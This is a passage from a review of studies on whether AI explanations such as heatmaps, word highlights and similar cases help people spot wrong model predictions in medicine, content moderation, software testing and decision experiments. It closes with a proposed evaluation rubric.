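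The 80% covers only codes the human coders had assigned. The model had predicted the code in 374 of the 586 cases. It had missed the code in the other 212, so in practice a reviewer would never have seen those highlights. Wrongly predicted codes are absent because coders don't mark evidence for a code they think doesn't apply. The result therefore measures how well the system finds evidence for correct codes, but not over-reliance. Beckh and colleagues recognize this and ask researchers to at least report how many wrongly predicted codes they left out.

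The human marks are also an uncertain standard. One team of coders marked just enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked all of it. In the notes that both teams read, they agreed on a code 331 times, but the first team's marks fell entirely within the second team's only 55 times. One coder marked only "the distant past" as evidence for a history of smoking.

Some of the models' extra highlights were drugs, such as acyclovir alongside shingles. Beckh and colleagues point out that a drug taken before admission hints at a disease, while one that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis explains nothing. For depressive disorder, a model highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression". An overlap score penalizes all these extra highlights equally, though a coder might learn something about the model from them.

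### Ratings that should fall when the prediction is wrong

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest statement of the failure-indicator criterion. Its "informative plausibility" guideline requires explanations to look plausible when the prediction is right and implausible when it is wrong. This is one of five guidelines based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. Under the other four, an explanation should be understandable to clinicians without technical knowledge, fit how they reason, truthfully reflect the model's decision process, and arrive quickly enough to use.

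By this standard, a high average plausibility rating alone doesn't show that an explanation method is good. Clinicians judge a prediction partly by whether its explanation seems reasonable, so a method whose explanations always seem reasonable encourages them to accept every prediction. Jin and colleagues warn that developers who select methods for plausibility alone may end up with deceptive explanations. They also require explanations to be truthful first, because otherwise a clinician may reject a correct prediction when only the heatmap method is at fault.

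In an invented example of the test, raters score two methods' highlights for the same five right and four wrong predictions, on a scale from 1 (implausible) to 5 (plausible).

| | Ratings for right predictions | Ratings for wrong predictions | Average of all nine | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.3 | 0.58 |
| Method B | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 0.88 |

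Separation is calculated by comparing every right prediction with every wrong one, which makes 20 pairs. A pair scores one point if the right prediction has the higher rating and half a point if the ratings tie, and the total is divided by 20. A score of 0.5 means that the ratings don't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right prediction is rated above every wrong one. The Mann–Whitney test, which Jin and colleagues used, uses the same count.

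Method A has a much higher average rating, but Method B is far more useful to a reviewer. With Method B, rejecting every prediction rated 2 or lower would remove three of the four wrong predictions and one of the five right ones. Removing three wrong predictions with Method A would require rejecting everything rated 4 or lower, including three right ones. Nine cases are too few for a real study, and the number of wrong predictions is usually the limiting factor because accurate models make few of them.

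Raters shouldn't be told which predictions are wrong, because knowing may lead them to score the explanations lower. An expert may still spot the mistake in the scan and give the highlights a low score because of it. To check for this, a second group could rate the same predictions with random highlights. If their ratings distinguish right predictions from wrong ones equally well, the real highlights can't be credited with the difference in the first group's ratings.

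### What Jin and colleagues found

Jin and colleagues applied the test to 16 common heatmap methods. One set of models classified brain tumors as lower or high grade from four kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, with about 89% accuracy. Another set checked images taken from three angles for tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

They scored plausibility by formula, because physicians disagreed so much in their ratings. On one measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the physicians scored 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.67. The formula starts with the share of each heatmap that falls inside the area a person marked as relevant, such as the tumor. It then takes a weighted average across the kinds of image:

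plausibility = Σ (wₘ × share inside the marked area in image m) / Σ wₘ

The weight wₘ measures how much image m contributes to the model's accuracy. If one image has a weight of 0.75 and 80% of its heatmap inside the tumor, and another has a weight of 0.25 and 40% inside, the score is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The score correlated with the physicians' average ratings at 0.59, so it is only a rough substitute for them.

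The table gives median scores for six of the methods. The researchers did not run two of these on the knee images.

| Heatmap method | Brain, right | Brain, wrong | Knee, right | Knee, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| DeepLift | 0.83 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.82 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Guided BackProp | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
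| Deconvolution | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

On the brain images, heatmaps for right predictions scored significantly higher than those for wrong ones with six of the 16 methods. The gap was largest for occlusion, which hides one patch of the image at a time and measures how the output changes. A developer choosing by average plausibility would instead have picked DeepLift or Guided GradCAM, whose heatmaps look nearly as good when the prediction is wrong. On the knee images, none of the 12 methods tested showed a difference.

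Even occlusion did not pass, because the scores for right and wrong predictions covered much the same range. A doctor looking at a single heatmap couldn't tell whether the prediction was right. The models made few mistakes on the brain images, and occlusion's 0.24 has a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.44.

Part of the difference also came from the tumors, because heatmaps were more plausible for high-grade tumors than for lower-grade ones, whatever the model predicted. Among predictions of a high-grade tumor, only occlusion and Feature Ablation heatmaps still scored significantly higher when the prediction was right. No method showed this difference among predictions of a lower-grade tumor.

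The task helps explain the weak results, because a heatmap centered on the tumor is plausible for either grade, much as "type 2 diabetes" supports either diabetes code. Jin and colleagues note that heatmaps help doctors locate a feature but don't show what is abnormal about it, and doctors found highlighted areas puzzling even when they agreed with the location.

The heatmaps for the knee images also had a problem with truthfulness, since removing the pixels they ranked as most important damaged the model's performance no more than removing random pixels. A heatmap that doesn't identify what the model used is unlikely to reveal that the model used the wrong thing.

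On the brain images, the plausibility scores of all 16 methods rose with the probability that the model gave its prediction. But a system can display that probability as a number, which a doctor can read in a second. A heatmap is useful as a failure indicator only if it reveals errors that the number does not, and Jin and colleagues found little sign of that.

In a companion study, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022), six neurosurgeons rated heatmaps for the same brain-tumor task. Agreement was lower still, at 0.16 on the same measure. Five of the six said they would look at a heatmap to verify a prediction. The researchers also saw doctors assume that the heatmap showed exactly how the model had reached its answer, then accept or reject the answer according to how reasonable the heatmap looked. This is sensible only if heatmaps look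 worse when the model is wrong, but the scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped in this study too.

In Beckh and colleagues' medical-coding study, the number of highlighted words was a possible warning sign. When the models highlighted fewer words for a code that coders had assigned, they were more likely to have missed that code. But a reviewer who sees only the proposed codes doesn't see the missed ones, so the finding can help with over-reliance only if short highlights are also more common beside wrongly proposed codes. Nobody has tested that on these data, because the wrong codes have no reference marks.

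### Highlights that point to faults in software

The failure-indicator criterion concerns mistakes by the model. Software developers also use highlights to indicate failure, but their highlights suggest a fault in the code under test, and the model can be entirely right about that fault.

*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic, 2026) presents FOCAL, a system of this kind. A software test usually sets up a situation, runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. Tools can generate the setup, but the check, known as the test oracle, is hard to write. FOCAL predicts PASS or FAIL from the setup and the code, without the check. When it predicts FAIL, it highlights the statements that contributed most to that prediction.

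A programmer who sees the highlights has to decide whether the code is broken or FOCAL has raised a false alarm. On projects outside its training data, only 16% of FOCAL's FAIL predictions were right, so most of the highlights a programmer saw on such a project would support a wrong prediction. FOCAL caught 4,856 failures, which implies about 25,000 false alarms, and missed 77% of the failures. An older system, SEER, was right on 86.72% of the same tests but caught less than 3% of the failures. Its accuracy could still be high because about 91% of the tests pass.

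Zhao and colleagues tested their highlights by removal. Earlier, comprehensiveness and sufficiency compared a model's performance across many notes. For a single prediction, let p(x) be the model's probability for its answer given the full input x, and let E be the highlighted part:

- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without E)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(E alone)

In one example, FOCAL gives FAIL a probability of 1.00. Removing three highlighted statements lowers it to 0.007, so comprehensiveness is about 0.99. Keeping only those three statements leaves the probability at 1.00, so sufficiency is 0, the ideal score. Tests on 300 predictions of FAIL followed, with random statements for comparison.

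| Test on three statements | Highlighted | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the probability of FAIL after removing all three | 0.3614 | 0.0319 |
| Predictions that flipped to PASS after removing all three | 52.33% | 6.00% |
| Predictions that a simple edit to one of them could flip to PASS | 85.7% | 10.3% |

For the last row, the researchers searched for a statement they could delete or replace to change the prediction. Keeping only the highlighted statements also preserved most of the model's confidence. These results are strong evidence of faithfulness, since the highlighted statements influence the model far more than random ones do.

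The tests can't show whether the code has a fault. If a harmless statement causes a false alarm, deleting it will also flip the prediction to PASS, and the highlight will score just as well. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate the 300 predictions into right and wrong ones, or ask anyone to rate the highlights for relevance, signs of failure or actionability. They leave for future work the question of usefulness to developers. They describe the edits as hypotheses about repairs, not as working fixes.

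### Scoring whether a reader can act

The actionability criterion has a precise meaning in automated fact-checking, where a system labels a claim true or false and explains why. An actionable explanation of a false claim identifies the error, corrects it and links to a source. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2025), in *FinGrAct*, built a scorer around this definition. A language model splits the claim into smaller ones, finds the false ones by comparing them with reliable evidence and works out the corrections. It then checks the explanation against this list and awards up to two points for each part:

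- detection (D): 2 if the explanation identifies every error, 1 if it identifies some, 0 if none
- correction (C): 2 if it corrects every error, 1 if some, 0 if none
- links (L): up to 1 for working links, 0.5 for relevant ones and 0.5 for ones that support the corrections

score = 5/6 × (D + C + L)

One training example for the human raters is the claim that Earth is flat and green. The explanation cites NASA images as showing that Earth is huge and not green, and links to a page about Jupiter. It identifies one of the two errors and, under the raters' instructions, counts as partly correcting them. The link works but is irrelevant. With one point for each part, the formula gives 2.5 out of 5.

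Three trained students rated explanations for 203 claims and agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on the same agreement measure that gave 0.53 for Jin's physicians. The automatic scores correlated with the students' ratings at 0.46. The correlation rose to 0.52 when the scorer could read the linked pages, which still leaves almost three-quarters of the variation in human ratings unexplained. Two general-purpose scorers that also read the pages had lower correlations, of 0.21 and 0.41.

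Language models also tend to overrate their own text. When GPT-4 rated its own explanations using one general-purpose method, its score exceeded the human rating by at least two points in 99 of the 203 cases. With FinGrAct's more detailed instructions, this happened in 17 cases, so breaking a rubric into small factual questions seems to help.

FinGrAct covers only explanations of why a claim is false, and the claims in its test set were false or partly false, so it can't show what happens when the system is wrong. Suppose a system labels a true warning about a drug as false, offers a "correction" and links to a page that seems to support it. The explanation tells the reader what to do, but following it could cause harm. The scorer treats the evidence it receives as reliable, so it would catch the error only if that evidence was better than the system's.

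### Clinicians' ratings of actionability

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, included wrong predictions. Their models predicted whether a COVID-19 patient needed to stay in hospital or could go home. Ten clinicians each reviewed ten real cases, five with right predictions followed by five with wrong ones. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong but not which.

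Each case came with three explanations. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, ranked facts about the patient by how strongly each pushed the prediction towards hospital or home. AraucanaXAI produced a small decision tree, and the third explanation showed the structure of a Bayesian network. The clinicians rated two statements about each explanation from 1 to 6, that it was easy to understand and that it "helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand".

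SHAP scored highest on both ratings, which tended to rise together. This may mean that clinicians find clear explanations more useful, or that they find it hard to rate usefulness separately from clarity. Two clinicians reviewed each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement in their ratings.

The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, so they disagreed in 14 of their 100 judgments. Even if all 14 disagreements were about wrong predictions, they still accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, so their over-reliance rate was at least 72%. The high ratings for helping with "a proper decision" therefore came from people who usually accepted wrong predictions.

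The explanations may not be responsible for all of this. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and two clinicians who thought aloud suggested that many of these cases were borderline. Showing the right predictions first may also have built trust. Nobody judged the cases without explanations, so we can't tell from this study how many wrong predictions the clinicians would have accepted anyway.

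The rating is ambiguous because a clinician might give a 6 whether the explanation confirmed a right prediction, exposed a wrong one or made a wrong one convincing. Bergomi and colleagues' main analysis pools the ratings across right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't separate these cases. It would be better to ask clinicians what they intend to do next and compare their answers with the truth.

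### Whether the scores predict real help

Ratings and automatic scores would still be useful if they predicted which explanations help people decide. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the meal photos described earlier. They asked people to judge the meals with the system's help, and also ran a common substitute task in which people used the explanations to guess the system's answer. Neither results on the substitute task nor people's ratings of trust and preference predicted results on the real task.

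Asking people to predict a system's answer doesn't test whether they can verify it. Someone who learns that a system mistakes churros for sweet potato fries can predict its answer, but still has to recognize that the answer is wrong. An explanation may therefore make a system more predictable without making its errors less persuasive.

*The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that heatmap methods' automatic scores also correlated poorly with how well people used the heatmaps to check an image classifier's answers. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. A heatmap that covers the dog gets a good location score but does little to help people tell one terrier breed from another.

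Newer rubrics use language models to judge longer explanations, and have similar problems. For *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) worked with surgeons, physicians, astronomers and psychologists to list what experts look for in seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A language model splits each explanation into claims and scores each one 1, 0.5 or 0 by how well it reflects the experts' list. The explanation's score is the average.

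One item on the sepsis list is that patients over 65 are at greater risk. The claims that one patient is at risk because they are 72 and that another is not at risk because they are 37 both get full marks. Both are sound reasoning about age, but a 37-year-old can still develop sepsis. Across the seven tasks, most correlations between these scores and the models' accuracy were weak or not significant. The researchers conclude that accurate models don't seem to reason as experts do. This is also a reason for reviewers not to treat an expert-sounding explanation as evidence of a correct answer, though the study didn't directly compare scores for right and wrong predictions.

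In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Each model wrote some explanations with attributions showing what had influenced the forecast and some without. Two language models then rated the explanations out of 5. Excluding one type of forecast that never came with attributions, explanations averaged 4.28 with attributions and 4.24 without. For overall helpfulness, those written without attributions scored slightly higher.

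The judges seem to have rated the writing more than the information in it. An explanation of the worst forecast could read as well as one of the best. The forecasts came from only three weeks, which the researchers chose because the errors differed clearly between models, from about 4% for the best to 36% for the worst.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose using automatic scores to filter explanations before involving people. They would first test consistency, meaning that small changes to the input shouldn't change the explanation much, and then plausibility and fidelity, their word for faithfulness. Only explanations that pass all three tests would go on to a study of usefulness with medical professionals. They accept that no score can replace that study.

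The plausibility filter could discard the explanations that reviewers most need. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background and score badly for plausibility, but it would reveal the flaw. A filter based on the gap in plausibility between right and wrong predictions would avoid this problem. Consistency and faithfulness are safer as early checks, since an explanation that changes at random or has nothing to do with the model can't reliably help people spot the model's errors.

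### A model rubric

The rubric below combines criteria from these studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. People score the first three items and a program calculates the fourth. Each item needs separate results for right and wrong predictions, with no combined average.

| Item | Score for each prediction | Good result when right | Good result when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: do the highlights address every part of the prediction, including any claim that something is absent? | 0 (no part) to 2 (every part) | High | High, because the highlights include the contrary evidence |
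| Sign of failure: judging by the highlights, how likely is the prediction to be wrong? | 0–100% | Low | High |
| Actionability: would you confirm, correct or escalate, and what would you correct it to? | 1 if the step suits the true answer, otherwise 0 | Mostly "confirm" | Mostly "escalate" or the right correction |
| Removal: does the model's probability fall more than when random material of the same length is removed? | Difference between the two falls | Above zero | Above zero |

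Raters should see right and wrong predictions in random order and learn the true answers only after they finish. A separate group should score the same predictions with random highlights. The sample needs enough wrong predictions to give a usable estimate, even if they are more frequent than in a reviewer's normal work. For the patient with neuropathy, the three diabetes phrases would score 1 for relevance, since they support "type 2 diabetes" but don't bear on "without complications". If raters also thought E11.9 was probably right and chose "confirm", the highlights would be classed under the rubric as persuasive evidence for a wrong code, even if they passed the removal test.

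## Experiments with highlighted words and image regions

Someone who rates a highlight as irrelevant may still accept the prediction, so researchers also need to study people's decisions. In the usual experiment, members of the public make a series of decisions with a model's help. Some see only the prediction, and others also see attribution highlights on words or image regions. Researchers hoped that odd highlights would help people notice wrong predictions. Experiments published from 2019 to 2022 mostly found that they didn't help, and later experiments looked for conditions in which they might.

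### Accepting more of everything

The fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier come from an experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019). In each condition, 80 online workers read 20 reviews apiece and decided whether each one was genuine. The model gave every word a learned weight, and the heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights, without showing whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

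People who saw only the prediction were right 61.9% of the time, and those who also saw the heatmap were right 72.5%. People followed the model in 78.7% of cases with the heatmap, compared with 73.4% when the shaded words were random.

Because there were only two possible answers, these figures are enough to work out how people did when the model was wrong. Let p be the model's accuracy (0.87) and F the over-reliance rate. Then:

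share of predictions followed − people's accuracy = (1 − p) × (2F − 1)

With the real heatmap, the left side is 0.787 − 0.725 = 0.062, so F is about 0.74. People therefore accepted about 79% of right predictions and 74% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of only about 0.2. In their own test, Lai and Tan found a significant difference between the two rates with the random heatmap but not with the real one, so highlighting the words the model really used did not detectably help people spot its errors.

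Other details shown beside the prediction also made people more likely to accept it. People followed the model more often when they were told it was about 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. This effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

### When agreeing with the model doesn't pay

Lai and Tan's participants could raise their accuracy just by agreeing with the model more often. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) avoided this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* by picking cases on which the model did badly.

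In the experiment, 480 online workers each read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed what share of readers would call each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges such as 25–50%. The right answers came from 54 other people who had rated the same comments. The model predicted the right range only 37.5% of the time, and the workers read in their instructions that it was "not entirely reliable".

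| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 10.2 |
| Highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction, no highlights | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 10.0 |

Seeing the model's prediction made people agree with it more, so their accuracy rose when the prediction was right and fell when it was wrong. Adding highlights made no significant difference to accuracy or agreement. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

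Highlights did change the kinds of mistake people made. When people weren't shown a prediction, highlights made them miss more toxic comments but call fewer harmless comments toxic. Carton and colleagues think people focused on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic ones elsewhere.

The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as "not toxic", which people seem to have found reassuring. With highlights, they tended to agree less with predictions of "toxic" and more with predictions of "not toxic". Highlights let readers question the phrases the model picked out, but don't direct them to insults it missed.

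Highlighting words from a simple list of toxic terms worked about as well as highlights from the neural network. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of highlights from a harmful-content classifier, suggests why neither kind exposes errors. When the classifier wrongly called a comment toxic, the highlight was sometimes a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. One such comment was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". The same words could appear in a toxic comment, so the highlight doesn't help a moderator tell the two apart.

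Highlighting words in a comment doesn't explain what the comment implies, which a moderator may need to know. *BiasX* (2023) tested written explanations with more than 450 people acting as moderators, who got better at detecting subtly toxic posts after receiving them.

The clearest benefit of highlights in Carton and colleagues' experiment was speed. People took 1.7 seconds longer per comment when they saw the prediction, but highlights removed the delay. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) also found that explanations saved time in a game and a simulated radiology task. However, the explanations didn't reduce over-reliance, and sometimes increased it.

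Ramírez and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019). Highlights reduced the effort of classifying texts without making crowd workers more accurate, and poor highlights could make them less accurate. Skipping text that isn't highlighted may explain both why people work faster and why they miss evidence.

### An average that hides two effects

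In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative. The model was right on 84% of them, and people alone were right on 82% of the beer reviews. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every answer whether they were correct. A third task used 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test, with written arguments instead of highlights.

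The comparison group saw the prediction and the model's confidence. On the beer reviews, this group scored 89%, better than people or the model alone. People who also saw highlights for the predicted answer scored about the same, 88%, because the highlights made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The written arguments had the same two effects on the law school questions.

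On the book reviews, by contrast, highlights raised people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the model make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. That is plausible, but the model made only eight errors on each set of reviews, so a few unusual reviews could also explain the difference.

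Highlights could add little to the confidence score. In each set, seven of the eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which the model was less confident. The error rate was 28% for those reviews and 4% for the other half, and a person could use the score without reading any highlighted words.

One of the researchers hand-picked short, persuasive phrases to highlight. More people rated these highlights useful than the automatic ones, but people's decisions were not significantly more accurate with them.

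### Faces, birds and lemons

Images might seem a better test, since anyone can see when a heatmap has landed in the wrong place. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess someone's age from a photo. Most of them also saw a model's guess, and some saw one of three heatmaps beside it:

- a real heatmap, which mostly marked the eyes, mouth and lines on the face
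- a heatmap from a flawed second model, trained on photos whose backgrounds had been altered to match the person's age, which often marked the background as well
- a random heatmap, which marked spots near the edge of the photo

The model's guesses were the same in all three conditions, so only the quality of the heatmap varied.

| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 |
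| Photo and model's guess | 8.4 |
| With real heatmap | 8.0 |
| With heatmap from the flawed model | 8.5 |
| With random heatmap | 8.7 |

The differences between the heatmaps were not statistically significant. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the model's, and neither of the bad heatmaps reduced it significantly, even on photos where the model was far off. People rated the real heatmaps 5.4 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, and the random ones 4.7. One person noticed that the system did a poor job of finding the face but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded right.

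The experiment doesn't rule out that random heatmaps moved people's guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the model's, which Chu and colleagues consider a sizable difference. But if seeing a wall highlighted made people doubt the prediction, the effect was too small to detect with more than 80 people in each condition.

In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four methods of explaining image classifications on nearly 1,000 people. One was GradCAM, a common heatmap method, and two others compared parts of an image with typical examples that the model had learned. People tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong. The explanations weren't distinct enough for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

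*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of these tests. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and they didn't see how strongly each example had influenced the model. The second objection applies only to the methods that use typical examples, so it doesn't explain the poor result for heatmaps.

A highlight sometimes makes a "wrong" prediction more convincing because the prediction is also a reasonable answer. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), a classifier answered "lemon" for an image whose official label was "pot pie". The explanation included a picture of a lemon with the pulp highlighted. For four ambiguous images, including this one, highlights raised people's average rating of the answer's correctness from 2.83 to 3.04. The researchers grouped the images after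 seeing the ratings, so the result is tentative. Some apparent over-reliance may therefore come from labels that allow only one answer.

### Checking as a cost

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, though not necessarily consciously. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Many researchers had instead attributed over-reliance to mental habits, such as fixing on the first answer one sees.

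Suppose, for example, that the model is right 80% of the time, a correct answer earns 50 cents, and checking always reveals the truth. Checking then raises a person's expected earnings by 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents. Suppose also that people value their time at 20 cents a minute, the experiment's rate of pay.

| Way of checking | Time | Cost | Worth 10 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard maze alone | 60 seconds | 20 cents | No |
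| Trace a highlighted path through a hard maze | 15 seconds | 5 cents | Yes |
| Solve an easy maze alone | 6 seconds | 2 cents | Yes |
| Trace a highlighted path through an easy maze | 6 seconds | 2 cents | Yes |

Checking the hard maze is worthwhile only if the path is highlighted, whereas people would check the easy maze either way. If a correct answer earned only 1 cent, the expected gain from checking would be 0.2 cents, and none of these checks would be worth the time.

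Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI gave the right exit 80% of the time. It also highlighted a path to the exit it gave, and when that exit was wrong, the path always crossed a wall.

| Change | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path to an easy maze (10 × 10 squares) | No clear change |
| Adding a highlighted path to a medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear change |
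| Adding a highlighted path to a hard maze (50 × 50) | Fell |
| Replacing written directions with a highlighted path, medium and hard mazes | Fell |
| Turning the path blue after it crosses a wall, hard maze | Fell to 0% |
| Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents, hard maze | Fell |

The researchers had predicted that over-reliance would fall on medium mazes too, so the results only partly match their prediction. Written directions such as "left, up, right" describe the same kind of path as a highlight, but people have to map each word onto the maze. These directions left over-reliance about the same as giving no explanation. In a separate test, people gave up nearly 2 cents more per maze to get a highlighted path than to get written directions.

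The 0% result comes from only 15 people, who each judged three wrong predictions shown with blue paths, so the true rate could be higher. Even if it were 2%, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no errors in 45 decisions. A system that can detect its path crossing a wall can also detect that its answer is wrong, and could withhold that answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues focused on over-reliance and didn't separately report how often people rejected correct predictions. Overall accuracy rose on the hard mazes, so people must have gained more correct answers when the prediction was wrong than they lost when it was right.

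These highlights also differ from those in the earlier experiments. People can check a path by seeing whether it crosses a wall, so it works like the certificates described in the theory of verifiability, but there is no comparable rule for checking highlighted words in a beer review. The researchers acknowledge this difference and leave open whether their results extend to highlighted phrases and image patches.

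### Hard to find or hard to decide

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested highlighted words at different levels of difficulty and got an apparently opposite result. In their study, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All saw a model's prediction, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

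The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked alone. If a is the share of people who chose the most common answer, then:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people choose evenly among the five professions. A biography counted as "easy" if it scored below 0.25, meaning more than 80% of people gave the same answer, and "hard" if it scored above 0.5, meaning fewer than 60% did.

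On easy biographies, people with highlights agreed with wrong predictions less often than people without them. The gap shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights agreed with them slightly more often. Wrong predictions still misled people who had highlights. Even on easy biographies, they chose the model's wrong answer more often than they did alone.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The effect of highlights on agreement changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not. When the researchers compared how much each group's agreement rose over working alone, highlights made no significant difference at any level of difficulty. These results come from 14 wrongly classified biographies, most of them in the middle of the difficulty range. The researchers had also removed biographies on which most volunteers made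 the same mistake as the model. This made over-reliance easier to measure, but it left out errors that people are especially likely to miss.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed only the wrong predictions. Participants also saw 14 right ones, and without those results we can't tell whether highlights helped people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones or just made them more suspicious.

The maze and biography results are compatible because "hard" means different things in each. In a hard maze, the answer takes effort to find but is easy to recognize once someone draws the path. In a hard biography, a person can read every word and still not know whether the subject is a physician or a professor, even with "university" and "patients" highlighted.

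### Similar cases instead of highlights

Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they either chose professions from biographies or judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. The participants first made 16 decisions alone, then repeated them with the model's predictions and one of two kinds of explanation.

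One kind of explanation showed how much each feature influenced the prediction, using colored highlights for biographies and a bar chart for incomes. The other showed the two most similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The table gives the share of correct answers, calculated from the researchers' published counts.

| Help given | Income, model right | Income, model wrong | Biographies, model right | Biographies, model wrong |
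|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 41% | 68% | 47% |
| Prediction and feature influence | 86% | 18% | 89% | 23% |
| Prediction and two similar cases | 91% | 38% | 85% | 49% |

People shown feature influence became more accurate when the model was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. People shown similar cases improved almost as much or more when the model was right, and their accuracy fell little or not at all when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 71% on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the model. Every prediction came with an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the highlights' effect on over-reliance from that of the prediction itself.

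The recordings help explain the losses. One participant said the colors led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. In ten decisions, people had chosen the right profession on their own but got it wrong after seeing the model's wrong prediction with highlights. In three of these they admitted they weren't sure, in three they agreed with the explanation, and in four they disagreed with it but accepted the prediction anyway.

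Odd feature weights also led a few people to reject correct predictions. Across both tasks, participants given this kind of explanation abandoned six of the 95 answers that they and the model had both got right, mainly because they disagreed with details of the explanation. Participants shown similar cases instead abandoned none of 88.

The advantage of similar cases came mostly from predictions where the model had also been wrong on both cases, which served as a warning. This happened for 23 of the 78 wrong predictions and none of the 130 right ones. People gave the right answer for 20 of those 23, but for only 14 of the other 55 wrong predictions. The similar cases met the failure-indicator criterion for those 23 predictions.

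Unlike highlights, the similar cases included the true answers, which gave people information that wasn't in the model's output. A developer could add the same warning to highlighted text without showing the full cases. But more than two-thirds of the wrong predictions had no warning, and people still made many mistakes without one.

### What the positive results have in common

In the successful experiments, people could see something on the screen that conflicted with the prediction and knew enough to recognize the conflict. A path crossed a wall, a biography plainly described another profession, or the model had failed on two nearly identical cases. The book reviews fit this pattern too, since most people could already tell when the model was wrong. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, showing only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions about shortest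 paths, spelling and grammar. People can also check these suggestions against rules they know.

The walls support Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify. The similar cases are closer to Guo and colleagues' view, because a model's errors on two other people's incomes make its prediction for this person less likely to be right but don't establish what this person earns.

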